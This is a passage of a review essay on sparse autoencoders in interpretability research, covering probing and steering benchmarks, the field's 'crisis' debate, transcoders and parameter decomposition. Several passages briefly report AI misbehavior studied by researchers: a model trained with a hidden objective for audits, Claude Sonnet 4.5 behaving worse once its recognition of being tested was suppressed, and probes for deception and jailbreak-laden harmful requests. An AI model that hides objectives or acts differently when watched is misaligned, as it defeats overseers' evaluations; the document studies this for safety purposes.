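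Researchers have tested the premise several times. Bricken and colleagues included a control with shuffled weights in 2023. Engels and colleagues tested whether features are one-dimensional in May 2024, ten months before the Matryoshka paper. Hindupur and colleagues examined the encoders' assumptions in 2025, and the studies of manifolds and weekdays followed in 2026. The last of these partly favored the premise, so new tests were not bound to count against it.

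The charge of leaving the premise untested is fairer when applied to the variant papers. Most of them compared designs by reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. An autoencoder could score well on all three even if the network's activations contained many circles, because a dozen latents can cover a circle accurately and each would be easy to describe. Gao and colleagues came closest to exposing a failure of the premise when they measured how error changes with the autoencoder's width. Researchers could have tested later variants on artificial data containing circles or other curved shapes, or compared a dictionary of directions with one of planes.

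SAEs did help reveal the problem, however. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping the latents of ordinary SAEs, which worked because they examined the latents in each group together instead of judging each one separately. This fits Kuhn's view that work within a framework can reveal its anomalies.

They then replaced the old hypothesis with a broader one, in which a feature can occupy several dimensions. This can still be tested, because it requires activations to be sums of a few features whose subspaces are almost at right angles. Smith warned that researchers often defend the feature hypothesis by making the word "feature" vaguer, and a definition loose enough to include any shape would make the hypothesis impossible to refute. The broader hypothesis keeps the original claim that activations are sparse sums. Bhalla and colleagues also assumed this in their model of manifolds,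 so it has had less direct testing than the idea that every feature is a line.

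## Do sparse autoencoders, old or new, beat simpler methods at useful tasks?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually don't beat simpler methods when people already know which concept they want to detect or control. In 2025 three teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on such tasks, and the simpler methods did better on average. Only one of the teams also compared SAE designs, and it found that newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. SAEs have been more successful at finding things that nobody was looking for, although when researchers tried simpler methods, those often found the same things.

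### Probing across 113 data sets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They expected SAEs to help most when training data is scarce or poor. If one latent already represents basketball players, a classifier should need few examples to find it and be less likely to rely on coincidences in the data.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they took the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of the text. They picked the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents. They used JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope with the highest L0 available at each of three widths, because a higher L0 gave better probes. That result fits Chanin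 and Garriga-Alonso's argument that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The five baselines, which all used the raw activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The team measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

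To simulate choosing a method without seeing the test answers, the team selected the method with the best validation score on each task and recorded its test AUC. They did this first with only the baselines, then with SAE probes added. Adding a method can lower the test AUC, because a weaker method sometimes gets the best validation score by chance. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

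The team then made the tasks harder by reducing the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these settings. The core results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs.

SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase. Its automatically generated description mentioned living rooms and parlors, but not that the latent worked mainly in English.

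An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Those probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their data sets, SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% when the SAE probes used only the last token, but the baselines still used only the last token. After the team added a baseline that learns which tokens to give the most weight, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, which suggests that much of the apparent gain came from a weak baseline, as in the metric-learning studies.

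### Did newer designs make better probes?

The team compared designs using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B for SAEBench. The team tested all seven SAEBench designs and an updated version of the ReLU design. For each SAE, they averaged the test AUC of its 16-latent probe over all the data sets, then took each design's best average across levels of L0.

Newer sparse autoencoders scored slightly higher than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread of the data. Newer designs also improved at most slightly in the harder conditions.

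This doesn't show that the designs are equally good. With only eight designs, the correlation between release date and score would have to reach about 0.7 to pass the usual significance test, so the test could easily miss a small real gain. But the same SAEs had differed clearly in reconstruction at low L0, without a comparable difference in probing. One reason may be that probes worked best at high L0, where most of the designs reconstructed about equally well.

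Later sae-probes results on the same tasks also showed almost no difference between Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. The search-based encoder of Vafaii and colleagues did better than other SAEs, but not better than the best baselines.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, studied one task in more depth, detecting when a user asks a chat model for help with something harmful. Their training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless requests from another. They added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying, and instructions that make a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking only for the number of words in it. The test data used different collections, jailbreaks and innocent instructions.

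A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on held-out data similar to its training data and above 0.999 on a new kind of data. The best single sparse autoencoder latent did worse on both. Probes that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on the familiar data, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the new data. The team had expected the latent probes to generalize better, because they thought a probe that relied on a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn coincidental patterns.

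The team wondered whether the SAEs had never learned the right concept. Gemma Scope's SAEs for chat models had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without real conversations. Training them further on conversations improved the SAE probes, but not enough to match the linear probe. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. On new data, it scored lower than the linear probe on real activations, by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the SAE trained further. The reconstructions were therefore missing some relevant information, which choosing better latents could not have recovered.

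Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior.

The reason the SAEs lost is less clear. The model may represent harmful intent not as one concept but as many related ones, which a linear probe can combine. Or the model may represent it as one concept that the SAEs failed to learn. The SynthSAEBench results showed that SAEs can lose to a linear probe even when the representation claim is true.

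The harmful-intent test used only JumpReLU SAEs, so it can't show whether newer designs help. The same post describes a new variant meant to remove latents that are active on more than about 10% of tokens. An ordinary L0 penalty doesn't specifically discourage such latents. It is the same for two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens as for one active on 19% and another on 1%. The new penalty also includes the square of each latent's frequency, so it is higher for the second pair, whose squares sum to 0.036 rather than 0.020.

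The new penalty largely eliminated the very frequent latents, with only a small loss of reconstruction quality. Smith and colleagues evaluated it by reconstruction and automated interpretability. When they gave more weight to more frequently active latents, gated SAEs, the oldest of the 2024 encoders, seemed the most interpretable at low L0. The team was unsure whether the penalty was an improvement overall, and these results contributed to its decision to do less research on SAEs.

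### Was probing the right test?

Sam Marks, who has used SAEs to remove biases from classifiers, argued in the discussion of the post that such probing experiments test the broader idea that classifiers generalize better if they depend on a few sensible concepts, not how good the SAE is. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might not produce probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. He thought the broader idea might have been true but had never considered the arguments for it strong.

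He preferred tests where a person reads the latents' descriptions and decides which ones a classifier can use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks, but had a language model rank the descriptions by relevance. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. It apparently lowered the AUC by 0.077 on the third, since they concluded that this task needed all eight latents. The gains were small compared with what the probes had lost when the data changed.

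A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it still counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. The large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, though a small one would not have been worrying.

Both points are reasonable because they concern different claims. The probing results are weak evidence against the recovery claim, since even a perfect dictionary might have lost to a linear probe, but they are good evidence against the usefulness claim for this kind of task, because someone who has labelled examples and wants a detector should train a linear probe.

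### Steering and detection in AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers express a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering and for detecting concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. Its 500 concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. This should have favored SAEs, because every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

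For each concept, the methods that need labels used 144 training examples, including texts GPT-4o-mini wrote that contained the concept. The detection test also included misleading texts that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it toward the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

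The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer with a zero on any rating gets zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
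| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

These are averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

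For detection, the main problem was finding the right latent. Choosing it by labelled examples rather than by its description raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. But a classifier that used only word counts from the text, not the model's activations, scored 0.914.

Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Linear probes also detected concepts very well but steered very poorly, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily produce it. Difference in means steered better than SAEs on average, but its win rate against them on individual concepts was only 59%, counting ties as half a win, compared with 94.5% for prompting.

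All the SAEs in AxBench were JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. Its results therefore can't show whether other designs would steer better.

### Choosing better latents for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They distinguished latents that respond to something in the input from latents that understandably affect the output. One latent in Gemma 2 activates on words like "primary". Turning it up had no effect at first, but at higher strengths the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". Turning up another latent produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few latents did both well, and those that affected the output were mostly in later layers.

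To find useful latents, they calculated the 20 tokens that each latent's direction promotes most. They then turned the latent up strongly while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether any of those tokens became likely. This output score requires one model run per latent and no labelled data.

On Gemma 2 9B, steering improved when they kept only latents with high output scores:

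| SAE steering in AxBench | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| New set-up, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| New set-up, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers, ReFT-r1 0.630 and 0.401, and prompting about 1.07 at both. SAEs were close to some methods that need labels, but still far behind prompting.

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but in their table filtering improves the score by a factor of only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain over the original result was present before filtering. Filtering also removes concepts, because each concept in AxBench comes from a particular latent. The filtered averages therefore appear to cover only concepts whose latents steer well, while the baselines' averages cover all 500.

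*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports that selecting latents, in this case by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token, raised average steering scores on three models. The relative gain was largest for Gemma 2 2B and smallest for Gemma 2 9B.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They started from the latents and gave them better labels, instead of starting from a concept and looking for a latent. The labels came from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts. A latent that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose the steering strength separately for each latent.

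On several forums, latents chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The output score contributed only modestly to the gains. SAEs with low and high L0 worked about equally well.

The paper's subtitle claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, which is true only in a limited sense. Prompting still did better on the same labels. The LoRA score came from AxBench, which used other concepts and slightly different layers. The new labels were probably easier, because prompting also improved on them, and LoRA might have improved too. Keeping only the best matches also makes the task different from AxBench's, because a user who needs to steer toward a particular concept can't replace it with one that the SAE represents well.

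Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with latents "controlled damage" and think it makes a model less useful in production. They see it mainly as a way to check whether a latent's label is right, because changing the latent tests its effect directly.

The benchmark *MAxBench* (September 2026) also selects latents using labelled examples rather than their published descriptions. It allows several latents to represent one concept, because a single latent may not match the concept cleanly. These choices make the comparison fairer to SAEs, but using labels removes one of the attractions of SAEs, which was that they wouldn't need any.

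Most of the progress since AxBench has come from choosing and labelling latents better. Both Arad et al. and Jørgensen and Hansen used the same family of 2024 JumpReLU SAEs that had done badly in AxBench. Their gains were much larger than any that a change in SAE design has produced on a practical task.

### Removing a bias without labels for it

One of the best-known successes comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and others. They start with a classifier that predicts people's professions from biographies but has learned to rely on gender. A person inspects the latents the classifier depends on and removes those that seem to be about gender. This method doesn't require collecting biographies in which gender and profession are uncorrelated.

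Later work found that a much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, also does well on this task. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that his method would work on harder cases. But deleting words only works if the unwanted cue consists of a few known words, so his argument for his method still applies to subtler cues.

Matryoshka SAEs had a large lead on SAEBench's automated version of this task, but given the doubts about that measure, the lead is weak evidence that they are better at the task itself.

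Karvonen and others also had success with SAEs when they tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for matching text, in its code. With little labelled data, suppressing SAE latents worked better than the baselines. Smith and colleagues considered most such successes niche or contrived, and noted that regular expressions are a simple concept that an SAE would probably capture easily.

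### Finding problems in data and models

SAEs also helped the DeepMind team find a flaw in their data. While building the harmful-intent dataset, the team noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. These corrections helped the linear probes as well as the SAE probes, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

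Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent for punctuation separated the two fairly well (AUC 0.82), because the AI texts tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, predictions from another latent differed from many of the labels and were often correct. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" was labelled grammatical. In a sample of the labels, a majority vote of three language models judged 25% to be wrong.

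Logistic regression could find both problems. When the team ran their classifier for AI text over millions of tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Their grammar classifier also picked out mislabelled sentences. The SAE's one remaining advantage was that its single grammar latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the latent was learned from ordinary text, while the classifier was trained on the faulty labels.

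Audit exercises are a harder test of discovery. Researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective, and auditors try to find it. Marks and others reported in 2025 that SAEs helped in such an exercise, but that semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning, was a good baseline. Marks concluded that it is easier than he had realized to understand a model's training data without looking inside the model. Auditors can only use this method if they have access to that data.

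These comparisons may be a little unfair to SAEs. Researchers found the punctuation cue with an SAE before checking whether a simpler method could find it, and a known problem is easier to recognize. The DeepMind team doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand. Public SAEs also come with descriptions of their latents, so a first look takes little work.

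### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the failures occur in detection, steering and unlearning, where someone specifies a concept in advance, and the successes occur in discovery, where the task is to find the concept. An "unknown" concept can still be a familiar one. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

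They also explain why SAEs should do worse than simpler methods on known concepts. Prompting steers well because developers train chat models to follow instructions. An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can't contain any information that the activations lack, and usually contain less. This loss of information is an incomplete explanation, because a representation with less information can still be easier to learn from when examples are few. Researchers hoped SAEs would have this advantage in the tests with scarce data, but SAEs didn't, and loss of information alone doesn't explain why.

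Their main example of discovery is hypothesis generation. A researcher with a set of news headlines and their click counts trains an SAE on representations of the headlines and looks for latents that predict clicks. A language model then describes those latents, giving the researcher possible explanations to test. Researchers can use the same approach to look for themes that distinguish the two parties' speeches in Congress. A linear probe can also predict clicks, but it gives a single direction that mixes the causes. How much the SAE adds depends on how it compares with other ways of generating explanations, such as asking a language model to read the headlines and suggest some.

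They also cite Anthropic research on which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. That research used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a later layer's output instead of reconstructing their own input.

The distinction fits many of the results. SAEs also lost to simpler methods at removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons, which is another known concept. The regular-expression study is one exception, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving. The distinction also does more to explain where SAEs fail than to show that they are better at discovery. A simpler method did well at each of the discovery tasks, which were finding the punctuation cue, the wrong grammar labels and the hidden objective.

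Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of it lies in cases where people know what they want to separate but have no data that separates it. For example, a model might answer with what it believes is true or with what it thinks the user believes. If the two agree in every example that people can check, a probe can't be trained on labelled data to distinguish them, but a person who reads the latents might be able to tell them apart. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common, since people willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could use that effort to create the missing data.

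## Did the field enter a crisis, and how did researchers respond?

In June 2025 Lee Sharkey, who had worked on some of the first SAEs for language models, argued that the field had entered a crisis in Kuhn's sense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already cut back its SAE research. Other researchers changed what their dictionaries predict, began decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations, or kept improving SAEs. These responses look more like a division of labor than a general crisis, although the hope of listing all of a model's features lost much of its support.

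### Sharkey's two waves

People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning too young to have a shared framework. Sharkey (2025) disagreed in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the field took its framework from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that explains thinking through networks of simple units. Like that tradition, mechanistic interpretability assumes that networks represent things, that many neurons can share in one representation, and that representations can be added together. It also uses similar methods. Looking for the text that most activates a latent resembles how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied visual neurons in 1959, and switching off part of a network resembles cooling part of a brain.

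Within this framework, Sharkey described two "waves", or smaller paradigms. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly tried to show that networks contain structure people can understand. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that ended this wave. The second wave began in 2022 with Elhage and colleagues' toy models, and SAEs soon became its main method.

Sharkey thought the second wave had built up its own anomalies. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, or a general way to tell where a multidimensional feature begins and ends. The framework did not explain why features are arranged as they are, such as the days of the week in a circle. Small dictionaries missed features, while large ones contained combinations of features, and splitting and absorption suggested that sparsity was the wrong goal. It was also unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or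 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Results on practical tasks were mixed.

Researchers had known about several of these problems since 2023 or 2024. Sharkey thought that DeepMind's negative results of March 2025 tipped the field into crisis. This fits Kuhn's view that an anomaly becomes more serious when it blocks an important application. Some people had left the field earlier. Tan explained in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (December 2024) that he wanted to study a model's goals and beliefs, not how it stores a particular fact.

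Sharkey had a stake in the argument because his team was developing the method he suggested as a possible successor. He called his account vague and subjective, and he acknowledged that second-wave research was still making real progress.

### Was there a paradigm to lose?

Commenting on the essay, Adam Shai agreed that neuroscience may not have supplied the right framework, but he doubted that Sharkey's alternative, parameter decomposition, was very different from existing work. He copied some of Sharkey's paragraphs and replaced "parameter" with "activation", and the argument still seemed to work. Sharkey replied that he had not called his method a new paradigm or even a new wave. He had designed it to solve the second wave's problems, so he expected it to share many of its ideas. He also wasn't sure that the question of paradigms much affected what researchers should do.

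Another commenter, TsviBT, argued that people say "pre-paradigmatic" because the field has no remotely satisfactory framework for the problems that matter. An earlier essay, *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, had examined several candidate frameworks. If TsviBT is right, there was never a successful framework that a crisis could disrupt. But SAE researchers shared a model problem, a set of metrics and a list of faults to repair, which is most of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. Sharkey can therefore be right that a framework existed even if his critics are right that it was a poor one.

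Commenters also questioned the history in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that many of the borrowed ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI research overlapped. Another objected that Sharkey had left out research on explainable AI, whose methods had failed in similar ways, making the disappointment with SAEs predictable.

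### DeepMind's change of priority

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that, without a list of a model's true features, the best way to judge SAEs was by whether they made something new possible. If SAEs were a large step forward, it should have been easy to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The team came to doubt SAEs because successes were scarce across several projects, rather than because of any single failure. They also doubted other sparse dictionaries and suspected that the field had over-invested in them.

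They wanted researchers to work less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding, explaining and fixing particular faults. They cited the Matryoshka SAE as an encouraging example. They did not call SAEs useless or ask everyone to stop working on them.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this into a general policy. The team recommends choosing a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in existing tests but had become much better at recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting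 prompts, and SAEs did no better.

The team also criticized its own SAE research. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, including improved designs, but felt it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. Lower reconstruction error was hard to interpret because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a given improvement would let people do. This criticism is especially credible because members of the team had developed gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

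Critics worried about what such a policy would exclude. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability research by its effect on a chosen practical measure. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. The policy does allow researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that can test the resulting insight. Two weeks is short for basic research, but the test can be a prediction about how a model will behave, so the policy does not limit researchers to work with an immediate use.

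### Dictionaries that predict something else

Other researchers kept sparse dictionaries but changed the training target. An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations, so it describes what is there but not how the network computes it. A *transcoder* takes a layer's input *x* and predicts its output *y*:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad L = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity term}$$

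A latent in a *cross-layer transcoder* has several output directions, so it can contribute to the predicted outputs of several layers. One latent can therefore represent something that ordinary transcoders would have to represent separately in each layer. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary jointly from several sets of activations. If the activations come from different models, researchers can use it to see which concepts the models share.

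Researchers use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active latent influenced later latents and the model's answer. They can also build these graphs from SAE latents, with an "error node" for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the error node has a large influence on the answer, the latents have missed something important. An incomplete dictionary can still be useful because researchers can see where it fails.

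These methods address the complaint that SAEs ignore computation, but they still use a sparse sum of fixed directions. They also show feature splitting. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents and found that the number in use grew almost in proportion to the total. They were also concerned that a transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and may compute the same output in a different way.

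### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* reports that Sharkey compares the method to "unmerging" a model, as if recovering many specialized networks that someone had combined into one. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

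In the current form, each weight matrix *W* is approximately a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Subcomponent *c* measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and writes that amount along $u_c$. A second small network estimates each subcomponent's *causal importance* for the current input, a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. The network's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of these multipliers, and a penalty keeps the importances low.

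To see why the combinations matter, suppose a layer receives the hour of the day as one of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle and copies it unchanged. An SAE might learn one latent per hour. A decomposition could likewise use twelve subcomponents, each copying only the part of the input that lies along its hour's direction. For any hour, one subcomponent gives the right output, so the other eleven seem unnecessary. But all twelve together multiply the input by 6. Adding a leftover piece that multiplies the input by −5 corrects the total, but the decomposition still fails because switching off only that piece makes the output six times too large. Two subcomponents, one for each coordinate, work in every combination.

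In this example, the method finds one two-dimensional mechanism where an SAE would find twelve latents. Sharkey had suggested in 2025 that requiring the pieces to sum to the original weights would probably prevent splitting and absorption. The example shows that this requirement alone isn't enough, and Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the result to the requirement about combinations.

The approach would also address several other anomalies. It defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Features would be arranged as they are because later mechanisms depend on that arrangement, and one mechanism could span several layers or attention heads. The pieces add up to the whole network, so nothing would be left out. One commenter fairly objected that researchers might explain many small pieces and be left with a large one that they can't explain.

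Parameter decomposition drops the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, but it still assumes another kind of sparsity, that the network uses only a small part of its mechanisms on each input.

### How far had parameter decomposition scaled by 2026?

The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), worked only on toy networks. Each component was as large as the whole network, and Apollo Research reported that the method needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced the simpler subcomponents in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, one subcomponent needs 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. The researchers tested random combinations of subcomponents during training and recovered the known mechanisms in a wider set of toy networks.

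In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a new version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Training now includes *adversarial* combinations, chosen to damage the output as much as possible, as well as random ones. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. When the researchers varied the method's capacity from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), so they saw no sign of splitting. Two subcomponents that were active on nearly every token accounted for much of the model's attention to recent tokens, and their effect was spread over several attention heads.

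Other results were weaker:

- **Accuracy:** With unneeded subcomponents switched off at random, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 27% of its original training. With only the needed ones on, the figure was 8–12%, depending on the cutoff.
- **Robustness:** The output changed moderately when an adversary had 20 steps to find a harmful combination, and completely with 160. The network therefore tolerates many combinations but not all of them.
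- **Comparison with transcoders:** The method reconstructed the model's behavior better at equal sparsity, but this general advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective. On a test of whether text examples fit together, the two scored about equally well if only subcomponents with an importance above 0.1 counted.

The researchers also edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects. LoRA is the fine-tuning method that also beat SAEs in AxBench. With ten examples, it did better than the edit on nearby text and worse elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues said they had picked a favorable case and tried only the first editing technique that came to mind. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, training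 worked better when it changed only the subcomponent whose description was exclusively about German.

In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. This was still a forecast, because their model was less than a hundredth the size of Gemma 2 9B, a common test case for SAEs. A commenter worried that the circuits behind deception might be active on many tokens, which would make them hard to separate by sparsity. The reply was that the method can find a mechanism that is always active, but would have trouble separating several such mechanisms in the same layer.

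### The case for persisting with SAEs

Work on SAE variants continued into 2026. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso defended this work, although he said SAEs had not helped in his own interpretability research. He considered them the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, and thought people had overreacted to the disappointments. Many latents are interpretable, and error nodes let researchers use SAEs that explain only about 80% of the variance. He took the similar scores for trained and random networks mainly as a sign that automated interpretability is still poor.

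He wanted researchers to try many designs, such as using earlier tokens to choose the active latents or training that choice with reinforcement learning. He also thought SAEs might improve once someone finds a better model of how networks represent concepts.

Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench results with Chanin give this some support, since they showed that training could clearly be improved, at least where activations really are sparse sums. His claim that finding concepts is the only way to fully understand a model is also too strong, because parameter decomposition is an attempt to understand models through their mechanisms.

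### What laboratories used in 2026

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it had experimented with three interpretability methods as "practical tools" in its alignment assessment: SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through that model. The SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and researchers used gradients to estimate which ones affected the model's behavior.

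DeepMind had kept SAEs as a tool for this kind of exploratory work. The work shows that a leading laboratory finds SAEs worth using, but not that they work better than alternatives. Goodfire, where Sharkey works, has published on both sides of the supposed divide. Its 2025 publications include a study of how SAEs scale, a system for Rakuten that detects personal information with SAE probes, and work on parameter decomposition.

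### Crisis, change of tools or division of labor?

Some of Kuhn's signs of crisis were present by 2025. Researchers disagreed about what a feature is and proposed replacements that start from different assumptions, and some doubted that true features exist. The goal of reverse-engineering a whole network had also lost prominent supporters. Neel Nanda of DeepMind thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him.

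DeepMind's own response was closer to a change of tools. Linear probes and steering vectors also treat a concept as a direction, so a researcher can prefer them to SAEs and still accept the weak form of the representation claim. Transcoders keep even more of the old framework. Only parameter decomposition replaces that framework's basic unit, and as of April 2026 the largest published test of the method was still on a small model.

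The groups also overlap more than rival camps in a scientific revolution usually do. Bart Bussmann, for example, helped design BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and also worked on the 2026 decomposition method, which uses *p*-annealing, a technique from SAE training. Much of the disagreement is about goals. Researchers can use a probe to detect a known concept, start with an SAE to explore an unfamiliar model, or try transcoders or parameter decomposition to learn how a network computes its answers. "Crisis" is a fair description for those who wanted a complete list of a model's features, because neither SAEs nor any replacement has produced one yet.
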